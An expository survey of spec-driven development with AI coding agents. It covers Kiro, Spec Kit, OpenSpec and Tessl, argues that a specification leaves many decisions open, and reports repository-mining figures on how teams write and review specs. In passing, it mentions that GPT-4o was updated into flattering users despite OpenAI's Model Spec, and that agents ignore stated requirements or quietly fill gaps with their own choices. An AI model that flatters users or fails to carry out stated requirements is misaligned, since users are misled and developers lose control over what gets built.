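# Spec-driven development: how far written specifications constrain coding agents

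## What spec-driven development is and how its tools work

Spec-driven development (SDD) is a way of building software in which a developer describes the program in writing before an artificial intelligence (AI) system writes the code. The developer, usually with an AI system's help, first sets down what the program should do, then how to build it and in what order. The practice spread in 2025, largely in reaction to "vibe coding", a looser way of working that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had named early that year. A vibe coder describes what they want in a chat window, looks at the result, and asks for changes until it seems right.

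The developer's intent then exists only in the chat. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that it disappears with the session, so teammates cannot review it and the next AI system to work on the code cannot read it. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) add that the same prompt can produce different code at another time, and that a developer who leaves the team takes the explanation with them. Their paper is conceptual and draws mostly on practitioners' writing, so it reports these concerns without measuring how often the problems occur.

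A short request also leaves out many requirements. In the standard example, from GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, a developer types "add photo sharing to my app", and the model has to guess at possibly thousands of unstated requirements. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, gives a fuller version. Users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, the app shrinks each photo to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side and puts it in a named storage service, and only the uploader can delete it. Piskala considers this enough for code that matches the developer's intent. It is certainly better, but it doesn't specify who can view the photos, which is a notable gap for a photo-sharing feature.

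### Specifications, acceptance criteria and instruction files

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a task with little supervision. A specification, or spec, is a structured natural-language document that states what software should do and guides a coding agent in building it. This definition follows *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* by Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks who tried three of the early tools. She offered it as her own attempt because she found no agreed definition and had heard people use "spec" for any detailed prompt. Another Thoughtworks writer is stricter and wants a specification to define external behavior precisely, including inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold before and after an operation, and the interfaces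 to other systems.

The most important sentences in a specification are usually its acceptance criteria, which are checkable conditions that the finished software must meet. For example, "a wrong email format produces an error message" is an acceptance criterion, but "the sign-up page should be friendly" is too vague to check.

Böckeler also distinguishes specifications from instruction files, which contain project rules that an agent loads in every session. She calls these files the "memory bank". Common examples are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which may contain a description of the architecture, a list of preferred libraries or an instruction to write tests first. An instruction file applies to all work on the code base, while a specification applies only to tasks that create or change the functionality it describes. When an agent makes a sensible choice on a point that the spec leaves open,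 it may therefore be following an instruction file.

### One feature, step by step, in Kiro

Kiro, a development environment from Amazon, has the simplest workflow for illustrating spec-driven development. Its *Requirements-First Workflow*, a documentation page from June 2026, uses website registration as a running example. The developer opens a new feature spec and types a few sentences. The page's sample prompt lists registration with email and password, secure login, password reset, logout, protection against brute-force attacks and email format checks.

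From such a prompt Kiro drafts a first file, requirements.md. It contains user stories, which describe who wants what and why, and acceptance criteria in a fixed sentence pattern: WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL respond in a certain way. The pattern is known as EARS, short for Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, and predates AI coding tools by many years. For registration, the page lists three criteria:

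- Valid registration data leads to a new user account.
- An email address that already exists leads to the error "Email already registered".
- An invalid email format leads to a validation error.

The sample prompt does not mention addresses that are already in use. The second criterion specifies how to handle them, including the wording of the message, which lets anyone type in an address and learn whether its owner has an account. Some websites accept this and others take care to avoid it. A developer who reads the requirements closely can object, but one who skims them approves this behavior without having considered it. The three criteria do not cover other matters, such as the minimum length of a password.

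Once the developer confirms the requirements, Kiro writes design.md, which covers the architecture, data models, interfaces, recommended technologies, error handling and testing strategy. After the developer reviews the design, Kiro writes tasks.md, which lists the tasks and their dependencies. In the version Böckeler used in September 2025, each task ended with the numbers of the requirements it served, which gives some traceability, meaning that a reader can link code to the requirement it implements. The developer can run tasks one at a time or all at once. Kiro's *Specs* explains that when the developer runs them all, the tool sorts them into waves, first running in parallel the tasks that don't depend on others, then the tasks they unblock. If the developer later changes the requirements, a "Refine" button updates the design and task list to match.

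Developers decide how closely to review the documents between phases. Kiro's tutorial *Using specs for complex work* tells users they can give detailed feedback on the design or just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on. The current documentation also describes a Quick Spec mode for features the developer understands well, in which Kiro generates all three files without approval gates. Another variant starts from the design, and a third starts from a bug, with a first file that records the current behavior, the expected behavior and the behavior that must not change. Amazon recommends ordinary chat for prototypes and quick exploration.

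### What Spec Kit, OpenSpec and Tessl do differently

GitHub released Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit, on 2 September 2025. It adds commands to whichever coding agent the developer already uses and has no editor of its own. Before the first feature, the developer and the agent draw up a "constitution", an instruction file of principles that apply to every change. GitHub's *Spec Kit* describes this as a one-time step per project. Each feature then goes through four commands. With "specify", the developer explains what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification. With "plan", the developer names the technologies, architecture and constraints, and the agent works out a technical plan. The "tasks" command breaks the plan into small units, such as GitHub's example "create a user registration endpoint that validates email format", and "implement" has the agent carry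 them out.

Spec Kit also has two optional checks. According to GitHub, "clarify" looks for underspecified areas before planning starts, and "analyze" compares the spec, plan and tasks before any code exists. The templates also contain checklists for each phase, but as Böckeler notes, the AI interprets them, so there is no guarantee that the agent will follow every item.

Fission AI's OpenSpec is mainly meant for changing a feature a second or third time. It keeps two folders in the code base. One holds capability specs, which describe how the system currently works, with one spec for each part of its behavior. The other holds changes, each with a proposal, a design, a task list and a "delta" that lists the requirements to be added or altered. If a team with a registration feature later decided to let people sign up through another service, it would write a delta against the existing account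 spec and leave the rest of that spec alone. In OpenSpec's example, a developer adds a dark mode with three commands: "propose" creates the documents, "apply" has the agent implement the tasks, and "archive" files the completed change under its date and updates the capability specs. These commands are recent. Version 1.0, in January 2026, rebuilt the workflow, removed the earlier commands and stopped generating AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, so tutorials from 2025 no longer match the tool.

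Tessl went furthest. In the private beta of its Framework, which Böckeler tried in September 2025, each specification corresponded to one code file. Tags in the spec marked what to generate and what to test, and one section defined the interfaces that other parts of the program rely on. A build command then produced the code file, which began with a comment saying not to edit it. The tool could also generate a specification from existing code.

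Tessl has since changed what it offers under this name. Tessl's *Spec-driven development*, in a copy from June 2026, describes a package of guidance files that any compatible agent can read, with "No special commands. No annotations. No framework." Its specs can cover one code file or many, and they link to the unit tests that verify each requirement. A former documentation address for the company's spec-driven workflow now shows an error notice suggesting pages about its agent, skills and plugins. The generated, do-not-edit code file is therefore best treated as a feature of the 2025 beta.

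Agarwal and colleagues compared what the other three tools prescribe, using the documentation for Spec Kit and OpenSpec as of early July 2026 and for Kiro as of October 2026.

| | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one spec covers | A feature | A change request | A capability, plus separate specs for each change |
| Where technical decisions go | Design file | Plan file | Design file |
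| Approval before coding | Between phases | The user starts each step | None required |
| Check of code against spec | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request | On request |
| After the change | The spec stays current | The team chooses | Capability spec stays current; the change goes to an archive |

All three tools use several documents before coding begins, but they compare the finished code with the specification only if someone asks (fourth row).

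### Three levels of commitment

The last row of the table corresponds to a classification that Böckeler proposed and that later writers, including Piskala, have taken up. It sorts SDD by what becomes of the specification once the code exists:

- **Spec-first:** the developer writes a specification for the task at hand and may discard it afterwards.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes.
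- **Spec-as-source:** the specification is the only thing people edit, and they never touch the code.

Each level builds on the one before, and every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first. OpenSpec is spec-anchored by design, since archiving a change updates the capability specs. Tessl's beta explored spec-as-source. Kiro and Spec Kit are harder to place because their level depends more on what a team does after the feature ships than on the software. Böckeler judged Kiro to be mostly spec-first, because none of the examples she found used a requirements document across several tasks. A year later, Agarwal and colleagues described Kiro, based on its documentation, as having a living spec for each feature. GitHub described specifications as "living, executable artifacts" from the start, but Spec Kit opened a new branch (a separate line of work in version control) for every spec,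 so Böckeler concluded that a spec lived only as long as the change request. GitHub didn't document the choice between keeping and updating specs until June 2026.

Spec-as-source is the most ambitious level and has the longest history outside AI. Piskala notes that engineers in the car industry design control algorithms as models in a program called Simulink, then generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. Unlike these generators, language models don't follow fixed rules, and Böckeler sees the resulting unpredictability as the trade-off for escaping the rigid notations that burdened earlier model-driven development.

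### The agent drafts, the person reviews

In most spec-driven tools, the agent writes the specification. The developer supplies a short description, the agent turns it into pages of requirements, design and tasks, and the developer reads and corrects the result. GitHub describes the roles this way: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Kiro's documentation divides the work in the same way, listing what the tool generates in each phase and, under the heading "Your role", what the developer should review. When Tessl launched its Framework, it called AI-generated specifications "vibe-specs". This division of work appears to match practice, since agents drafted the specs of nearly all the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed in 2026.

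This arrangement is a large part of the appeal because it removes most of the work of writing. But the developer may not have made every decision in the specification. The agent may have filled a gap in the prompt while drafting the requirements, as with the duplicate email address above, and then followed its own text while coding. The resulting code matches the specification perfectly, but that is little evidence that anyone wanted the behavior.

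### The spread since 2025 and what the makers promise

Agarwal and colleagues trace the practice of writing specifications before code back five decades. In their account, coding agents changed the practice because they can work from ordinary prose. A specification no longer has to be formal or tied to a special code generator, and a developer can produce one in minutes by talking with the agent that will build from it. Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec all date from 2025, and Tessl announced its first products on 16 September that year, two weeks after Spec Kit's release. As of July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found spec files in more than 73,000 public code repositories, and almost all of the files were first added in 2025 or later.

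The tools' makers vary in how much they claim. The most modest claim is Tabish's in *OpenSpec*, the founder's pitch for the tool, that unlike an agent's built-in planning mode, "specs don't vanish when you close the chat". This is easy to accept, since a file under version control does outlast a conversation. Tabish also argues that the real bottleneck is "underspecification" and not the model, but this causal claim is much harder to verify. Podjarny (2025), in *Announcing Tessl's Products to Unlock the Power of Agents*, has a lower opinion of the agents, calling them "unreliable and overconfident", and his company's remedy is to surround them with specifications, tests and "hard guardrails".

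GitHub makes the boldest claim. In its announcement, it promises to turn vague prompts into "clear intent that coding agents can reliably execute" and says that the specification "determines what gets built". Taken literally, this leaves the agent nothing to decide. GitHub is more cautious when describing the workflow in the same announcement, and asks developers to check at every phase for omissions and edge cases that the AI missed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the evidence for such promises rarely comes from outside the proponents' own projects.

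## What a specification can and cannot settle in principle

Almost any specification fits many programs, although GitHub's announcement promises that the specification "determines what gets built". In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, the software writer Hillel Wayne describes a specification as corresponding to a set of possible programs, with any actual code being one member. Each sentence added to the specification removes some programs from the set. Wayne's example is a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometers, which could mean a phone app or a command-line script. Adding "a textbox on a website" rules out both, but leaves open whether the tool multiplies by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, so 100 miles may come out as 160 kilometers or 160.9.

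Wayne calls a specification sufficient when its author would be satisfied with any program that fits it, leaving aside bad-faith ones such as a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, set nearly the same standard for requirements documents: a product that satisfies every statement should be acceptable. They also wanted every statement to hold for all acceptable products, so that the document doesn't exclude good programs.

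Both definitions are strict because they refer to every program that fits the specification. Wayne is more lenient at one point, when he suggests that the specification was sufficient if the customer is happy with whatever Claude makes. This doesn't follow from his definition. One good result shows only that at least one program that fits the specification is acceptable, and the next attempt may produce one that isn't.

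### One sentence, ten open decisions

The sentence "A user can export their orders as a CSV file" leaves at least ten open decisions, which are choices about the software that the specification does not settle. CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text format for tables that spreadsheet programs can open. The table reduces each decision to two options.

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
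| Rows | One per order | One per item ordered |
| Columns | Order details only | Delivery address as well |
| Cancelled orders | Included | Left out |
| Time zone | Universal time (UTC) | The user's local time |
| Amounts | With tax | Without tax |
| Separator | Comma | Semicolon |
| Text encoding | UTF-8 | An older Windows encoding |
| File name | Always the same | Contains the date |
| Text starting with "=" | Unchanged | Altered so that a spreadsheet won't run it as a formula |
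| Permission to download | Only after signing in | Anyone who has the file's web address |

With these differences alone, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs satisfy the sentence. Each decision the developer settles halves that number, so specifying the rows, cancelled orders, time zone and separator leaves 2⁶ = 64 programs.

This developer has settled 40% of the decisions and ruled out 94% of the programs. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims that a specification decides a certain share of the software has to say whether they are counting decisions or programs. The model is also simpler than real software, where decisions often have more than two options and depend on each other. For example, a developer who chooses one row per item must then decide whether to repeat the order total on every row, which would inflate any sum of that column.

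A more serious problem is that counting the possible programs gives every decision the same weight. Suppose a second developer specifies the columns, encoding, formulas and who may download the file, limiting downloads to users who have signed in. This also leaves 64 programs. But half of the first developer's 64 programs let anyone with the right web address download a customer's orders, and none of the second developer's do. A user can fix an unhelpful file name in seconds, while exposed orders can harm customers for months before anyone notices. Weighting decisions sensibly would require knowing how likely the agent is to choose something the developer would reject, how much damage that would do and how soon someone would discover it.

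### Where decisions come from

Decisions also differ in who made them. Each one in the finished export has one of five origins:

1. A person stated it and the agent carried it out. For example, a product manager asks for cancelled orders, and the file includes them.
2. The agent proposed it in a draft and a person approved it. The draft puts all times in UTC, and the developer confirms the document.
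3. The specification left it open and the agent copied existing code. The website's invoice export uses semicolons, so the order export does too. A pattern that an agent copies in this way is a repository precedent.
4. The specification left it open and the agent used its default, which is the option it picks when neither instructions nor existing code point to one. The agent calls the file "orders.csv".
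5. The specification stated it but the agent did not carry it out. The document requires users to sign in, and the download works without it.

If a person writes a rule in an instruction file and the agent follows it, the decision has the first origin, even though the rule is outside the specification. Böckeler saw something close to the fifth origin while using Spec Kit. The planning notes described existing classes, but the agent treated the descriptions as new requirements and generated the classes again.

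Someone who approves a plan may have read it carefully or only glanced at it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional conference organizer, Nikos, who wants to control what people can see on a page about a submitted paper. An ordinary planning agent gives him a long plan that mentions hiding the reviewers' identities from authors. Nikos accepts it without noticing that reviewers can still see who wrote the paper, or that he had a choice between single-blind and double-blind review.

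The tool Aporia asks the programmer yes-or-no questions, records the answers and writes tests for each one. In a study of 14 programmers who added features to a code base, participants understood the resulting code more accurately with Aporia than with a baseline planning agent. The sample is small, and the tool's questions can miss requirements. Even in the invented scenario, Aporia never asks whether administrators should see all the details, so Nikos has to think of this himself.

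### Predictable software that nobody chose

Nobody can tell from the finished code alone where a decision came from. Times in UTC look the same whether a product manager asked for them or the agent always uses them. This makes it hard to judge a specification by how consistently agents build from it. Suppose ten agents work from the first developer's specification, which settles four decisions, and all make the same six remaining choices. The software looks fully specified, but the agents may have made those six choices because they share the same defaults, without any person having chosen them.

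The defaults don't have to be very strong for one of the 64 admissible programs to account for more than half of the results. If an agent picks its usual option nine times out of ten on each of the six open decisions, independently, it picks all six usual options in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its attempts.

A more informative test is to change the specification. Suppose a sentence in the specification says to export times in UTC. If the developer replaces "UTC" with "local time" and the exported times change to local time, the sentence controls the time zone. If the developer deletes the sentence and the times stay in UTC, the agent would have chosen UTC anyway, even though a person specified it. Experimenters can measure an agent's defaults in a similar way by leaving a point out of the specification, and they can compare independent implementations to see how far they agree.

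Predictability is still useful, since developers can learn a stable default and correct it where necessary. But a new version of the model may have a different default, which would change the export even if nobody had edited the specification.

### Is a complete specification already a program?

A longer specification can settle more of the open decisions, but an old objection is that one detailed enough to settle them all would itself be a program, and just as much work to write. The objection builds on computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). Dijkstra doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make life easier for people, because communicating across an interface also takes work, and changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He valued formal notation because a few simple rules can rule out nonsense,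 whereas ordinary language makes it easy to produce statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". In the CSV example, "their orders" seems clear but becomes ambiguous when two employees share a company account.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as difficult to build as to use. Coding agents now exist, so the remaining dispute is over how difficult they are to use.

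Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, applies the objection to a recent case. OpenAI's Symphony, a program that coordinates coding agents, comes with a specification that readers can give their own agent to build the program. Gonzalez finds that much of this document is effectively code. For example, one line sets the delay before retrying a failed task at min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum) milliseconds, with a default maximum of 300,000. The delay starts at ten seconds and doubles with each retry until the sixth, when it reaches the five-minute cap. "Wait longer after each failure" would be easier to read but would leave these numbers unspecified. Specifying them requires a formula as precise as the line of code that implements it.

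Gonzalez then asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the specification in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it showed no error messages, it made no progress on the sample task of creating a blank repository. She concludes that the specification still fails to produce a working program reliably. This single attempt in one language doesn't show whether the specification lacked details or the agent failed to follow the ones it contained. She also cites YAML, a data format with an extremely detailed specification and its own test suite. By her account, most implementations still don't fully conform to the specification. This suggests that failure to follow a specification is a real problem that more detail would not solve.

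The length of a specification is also a poor guide to how many decisions it settles. Symphony's specification is one-sixth the size of the accompanying implementation. According to classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written*, the library that Breunig (2026) discusses in *Learnings from a No-Code Library* consisted of 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests, from which Claude produced 250 lines of Python, so the specification was twice as long as the code.

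Wayne answers the objection that a specification is code by arguing that the two differ as long as more than one program fits the specification. He is right, because the objection is strictly true only if the document settles all ten decisions about the export and every smaller choice beneath them, which hardly anyone needs. But the objection still applies to individual decisions. Where the exact behavior matters, someone has to describe it about as exactly as code would. Böckeler ran into this with Tessl's beta, which produced different code when she ran it several times on the same specification. She had to make the text more and more specific to make the results more repeatable.

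### Do most details need a person?

Supporters of spec-as-source can answer that most of these details don't deserve a person's attention. In his conference talk *The New Code*, Grove (2025), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, estimates that code makes up 10 to 20% of the value a programmer provides. The rest is communication, such as understanding users, planning, and checking whether the software solved their problem. The percentages are a guess, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He compares a coding model to a compiler, which translates source code into a binary that a machine can run. Programmers keep the source and regenerate the binary as needed. When they prompt a model, however, they keep the generated code and throw away the prompt that expressed what they wanted. Grove would keep a specification as the source, and expects a sufficiently robust one to yield good programs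 in several languages, as well as documentation and tutorials.

A popular version of this position is that source code is the new assembly language, a low-level notation that most programmers no longer need to read. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* calls this partly right but objects that it lumps together two kinds of work just because both end up in source files.

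A compiler makes many choices that nobody reviews, such as where in the processor to hold a value. Programmers can ignore these choices because the language's rules fix what the program must do, whichever option the compiler takes. Coding agents offer no such guarantee. Some of their choices, such as the name of an internal variable, don't affect users, but others determine who can download a customer's orders. A person can safely delegate a decision if they would accept any option the agent might reasonably pick, which is Wayne's test of sufficiency applied to a single decision.

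To apply this test, the person has to know that the decision exists. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, discuss tacit knowledge, which people don't pass on because they don't realize they have it or struggle to put it into words. They expect language models to do poorly on questions that depend on it, since unwritten needs rarely end up in training data. If they are right, agents' defaults should work well for common conventions, such as UTF-8 encoding, and badly for unwritten local ones, which is where Grove's argument is weakest. An accounting department may, for example, count an order in the month it ships and never have written this down because everyone in the office knows it.

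Grove also acknowledges that prose has limits. His main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and pairs each clause with difficult test prompts because wording alone can't always convey the nuance. The Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The section didn't prevent this, but according to Grove it let people identify the behavior as a bug. A specification can therefore be a useful standard for judging software even when the software doesn't follow it.

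### Decisions that only appear during the work

So far, the dispute has been about decisions that someone could in principle list before coding begins. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two reasons why decisions can't always be listed in advance. First, the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, a programmer who implements a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed) as an array may have to impose a maximum size that the specification didn't mention. Second, the implementation may suggest a new feature. If a programmer builds a text editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine that supports wild cards, the team may decide to add them to the specification.

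Parnas and Clements argue that the people who commission software usually don't know exactly what they want, and that even when the requirements are known, many details "only become known to us as we progress in the implementation". Some of these discoveries invalidate the design, so the developers have to backtrack.

The order export could easily run into this. Suppose a customer has 200,000 orders, and the server can't finish the file before the browser's request times out. The developers move the export to a background job that emails the customer a link when the file is ready. Someone then has to decide how long the link should work, which wasn't a question when the export was an immediate download.

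Writing a specification first can still help. Parnas and Clements recommend it because looking for the facts early leads to better designs and less backtracking. They also tell developers to revise the documents afterwards as if they had planned the final design from the start, which they call faking it. Breunig similarly describes spec-driven development as a feedback loop. But a person who approves a specification before coding cannot have settled the questions that only coding raises. An agent working through the task list unattended will be the first to encounter the expiring link, and unless it stops to ask, it will pick a duration itself.

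Human programmers have long done the same. Parnas and Clements complained that most requirements documents leave programmers to decide what happens when part of a system fails, although programmers are often unfamiliar with the application. One of their remedies was to mark the incomplete areas. In a specification for a coding agent, a line such as "Undecided: what happens with very large exports. Ask first" would take a few seconds to write, but this only helps with gaps that the author knows about.

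### When the program is correct but the purpose fails

A specification can also settle every relevant decision about the program and still not achieve what people wanted. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) explains how. As Zave describes it, the paper sets out precisely how requirements, specifications and domain knowledge relate to each other. It distinguishes the machine that developers build from its environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following the paper, defines as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. A requirement (R) is a condition that people want to bring about in the environment. Domain knowledge (K) is what is true of the environment anyway, and the specification (S) describes how the machine should behave. The developers succeed if they can show that

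S, K ⊢ R

which means that the requirement follows logically from the specification and the domain knowledge together. This is often called a satisfaction argument.

For the order export, the requirement might be that an accountant can open the file and add up the month's orders. The specification is that the program writes one order per line, with commas between the values. To conclude that this satisfies the requirement, we also need the domain knowledge that the accountant's spreadsheet program splits each line at the commas. With German regional settings, Excel normally expects semicolons, because Germans use the comma as a decimal mark. Each order then lands in a single column, and the accountant cannot add anything up. The program still meets its specification and passes every test derived from it. Describing the commas in more detail would not help, because the mistake is in the assumption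 about the accountant's computer.

The files in current tools make it easy to miss such assumptions. In Kiro's requirements.md, the user stories are closest to requirements in Zave and Jackson's sense because they include the reason for a feature. The "THE SYSTEM SHALL" criteria are specifications because they describe the machine. The three criteria in Kiro's registration example don't record what must be true of the outside world for the feature to serve its purpose. An agent that drafts such criteria relies on assumptions about the world, and a reviewer may check every line without asking what those assumptions are.

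### What model-driven development showed

Developers tried to generate business software from high-level descriptions long before language models. In model-driven development, which Böckeler used in several projects early in her career, teams described a program in customized diagrams or a small purpose-built language and built generators that turned these models into code. The generators handled open decisions very differently from coding agents. If the model of an export did not mention the time zone, the generator could apply the same human-written rule every time. The resulting software was predictable, and people had chosen its features, although the generator's builders made many of the choices once for all later programs.

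This approach made exceptions hard to handle. To treat one export differently, someone might have to extend the modeling language or the generator. Böckeler thinks model-driven development never caught on for business applications because it worked at an awkward level of abstraction and created too much overhead and too many constraints. It was more successful in automotive control software, perhaps because a specialized notation can cover most of the decisions that matter there.

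Working from prose removes some of this overhead, but Böckeler points out that the rigid notation also had an advantage. Because programs could parse the models, tools could help authors make them valid, complete and consistent. Such a tool could report a missing time zone as an error, whereas a coding agent working from prose can fill the gap itself and deliver an export that appears finished. Böckeler therefore wonders whether spec-as-source might combine the disadvantages of both approaches, "Inflexibility and non-determinism". Developers would have to make every change through the specification, and the same specification could still produce different code the next time.

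## What public repositories show about specifications and their authors

Many developers publish their specifications alongside their code. In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories into a corpus called SpecMine. Most of the files (92%) first appeared in 2026.

The researchers searched for files named spec.md or specs.md, the names most tools use. Kiro's requirements.md files don't match, so they collected 32,972 of those separately and counted them as specs. The two searches together found 503,767 specs in 85,300 repositories.

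### From 85,300 repositories to 266

Many of these repositories are homework, copied templates or one-off experiments. A single app generator, caffeine.ai, produced 13,749 of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore based their findings on a much smaller sample, selected with five filters. In the table, a star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a commit is a saved set of changes.

| Filter, applied in turn | Repositories left | Specs left |
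|---|---|---|
| None | 85,300 | 503,767 |
| File location matches a known SDD tool | 48,732 | 396,818 |
| At least 10 stars | 1,446 | 50,858 |
| Public, not archived, not a copy of another project | 1,444 | 50,836 |
| Recognized open-source license | 1,031 | 42,813 |
| At least 10 commits that touch specs | 266 | 36,890 |

The final sample has 0.3% of the repositories but 7% of the specifications. It covers projects that attracted some attention and whose developers kept writing specifications, so it provides little evidence about people who try a tool once.

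The filters also changed the mix of tools. Kiro appears in 12,497 repositories of the full corpus, ahead of Spec Kit with 10,619 and OpenSpec with 8,926. But only 13 Kiro repositories are in the sample, compared with 71 for Spec Kit and 165 for OpenSpec. Most Kiro projects that had enough stars and a license failed the last filter, which required at least ten commits to their requirements files. OpenSpec supplies 78.4% of the remaining files, so any percentage of "all specs" in this sample mainly reflects OpenSpec.

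### Most specifications also say how to build the software

Agarwal and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label 1,000 of the documents. They drew equally from 13 document types, such as Kiro's requirements files and OpenSpec's archived changes, then weighted the results by the number of files of each type. The labels recorded whether a document stated requirements and whether it stated implementation detail, meaning how to build the software. The model had to quote supporting text for every label.

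Nearly all the specs stated requirements, but an estimated 77.6% also contained implementation detail, and in 58.2% it took up a section or more. Three-quarters of the specs with implementation detail named specific classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. This goes against the advice in both OpenSpec and Spec Kit to keep such detail in the design or plan file.

The paper reports only one check on the model's judgments, which found that 98.3% of the quotations for these content labels matched the source text. The model therefore rarely invented evidence, but it may have put genuine sentences in the wrong category, because the boundary is often unclear. For example, "Retry after ten seconds" could be a requirement or an implementation choice. The 77.6% is therefore best read as "a large majority".

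A specification full of technical detail may leave the important decisions open. The specification for the order export could name the class that writes the file and the exact CSV library version without mentioning who may download the result. The class name may also be the agent's own proposal, which a person approved without caring either way. Such names go out of date whenever a developer reorganizes the code, even if the software behaves the same. Agarwal and colleagues infer that detailed specifications go out of date sooner, although they did not measure this.

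Specs also retain headings and wording from the tools' templates. Eighty-one percent of OpenSpec's capability specs have a section headed "requirements", and 87% of the files from Conductor, a tool for Google's Gemini command-line agent, have one headed "acceptance criteria". Half of Spec Kit's feature specs still contain the word "(mandatory)", which the template puts next to certain headings. The text below those headings may be entirely specific to the project, but the template has influenced which topics come up. If a template has no heading for permissions, the agent and the reviewer get no reminder from it to discuss them.

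The same model classified the purpose of each spec, with more than one label allowed. An estimated 82% described new features, 24.3% described restructuring existing code, 16.5% bug fixes and 11.6% performance improvements. This fits with what practitioners told the same researchers, that they often skip specifications for bugs and small tasks. The figures don't show what share of bug fixes had a specification, since a fix without one leaves no spec file to count. Such a fix can change what the software does while any existing specification stays the same.

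### Living specs and change records

Projects keep their specifications in two main ways. A living spec, the kind a spec-anchored team keeps, describes how part of the system should behave now. An accumulated change record has one document for each change, which the team leaves unchanged once the work is finished.

Suppose a team builds an order export in March, adds delivery addresses in May and removes them in June for privacy reasons. A living spec would now describe an export without addresses. A change record would contain three documents, and the one from May would still require addresses. To find the current rule, a reader would have to go through all three in order. The advantage is that the record shows the team once included addresses and later removed them. It may not show why, because most archived records are agents' descriptions of what changed, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

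Change records can also mislead agents. An agent that searches the project for "export" might open the document from May and treat it as current. Agarwal and colleagues raise this risk for records that stay among the working files, but they have no figures on how often it happens.

OpenSpec is the only tool for which the researchers could count both archived changes and living specs, because it keeps them in separate folders. The sample contains 19,067 archived changes and 6,644 capability specs, which are OpenSpec's living specs. Every change adds a file to the archive, but a capability has only one spec, however often it changes, so the ratio of nearly three to one doesn't mean that teams neglect their living specs.

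| Document type | Median length in words | Implementation detail in a section or more | Only one recorded commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec capability specs | 527 | 75% | 47% |
| OpenSpec open changes | 334 | 55% | 84% |
| OpenSpec archived changes | 292 | 40% | 95% |
| Spec Kit feature specs | 1,286 | 88% | 74% |
| Kiro requirements files | 877 | 75% | 74% |

Across the whole sample, 81.5% of spec files have only one recorded commit. About half of these files are archived changes, which nobody is supposed to edit, so the figure alone doesn't show that developers write specifications once and then forget them. Without the archived changes, the share with one commit falls to about two-thirds.

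The count also misses some revisions. When OpenSpec archives a change, it moves the change to a new folder, and the histories the researchers retrieved don't follow files to their new location, so a document edited ten times before archiving can appear to have had no edits. Developers may also combine several commits into one before publishing them, which hides the steps in between.

Capability specs stay in the same place, so their histories are more reliable. Just over half have more than one commit, and 30.2% have at least three. This is decent evidence that many projects keep these specs somewhat up to date. However, OpenSpec's archive command updates them as part of the workflow, so a new commit doesn't prove that a person reconsidered the text. A spec with a single commit isn't necessarily out of date either, because the feature may not have changed, and no project in the sample had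 used its tool for a full year.

### Who writes and who reviews

Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. This is largely because many of them have only one commit, and so can have only one author. Among files with several commits, only about 9% have a second author. In 63% of the 266 repositories, only one person has ever committed a change to any spec. Repository owners and each project's three most frequent committers made 90% of all spec commits.

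In these figures, a file's author is whoever committed it, even if an agent drafted all of it. The figures therefore show who added each document to the project, but not who made the decisions in it.

Specs rarely show signs of review by a second person. On GitHub, developers can submit a change as a pull request, which lets others comment on individual lines before the change becomes part of the project. Agarwal and colleagues found 1,731 such comments on specs in the whole sample, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies in discussions that someone else, often a bot, had started. Only 112 of the 545 opened a new discussion. Of the 266 repositories, 210 had no line comments on specs.

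Review may still have happened elsewhere. Some projects commit specs directly, without a pull request, and colleagues can discuss a document in a meeting or a chat. The repository also doesn't show corrections a developer made to the agent's draft before committing it, so the figures are very weak evidence of how carefully that first reader worked. They do suggest that in popular open-source projects a second person seldom questions a specification in public, so if the first reader overlooks a decision the agent made, there is often no visible second check.

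### Scoring specifications against a standard

A long and frequently revised specification may still be a poor one. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, tried to judge quality by scoring the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source repositories. Seven of their ten quality dimensions came from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering. Three of these seven measure whether each requirement is unambiguous, states a single obligation and is verifiable. The other four measure whether the documents are complete, consistent, comprehensible and in line with the project's own conventions.

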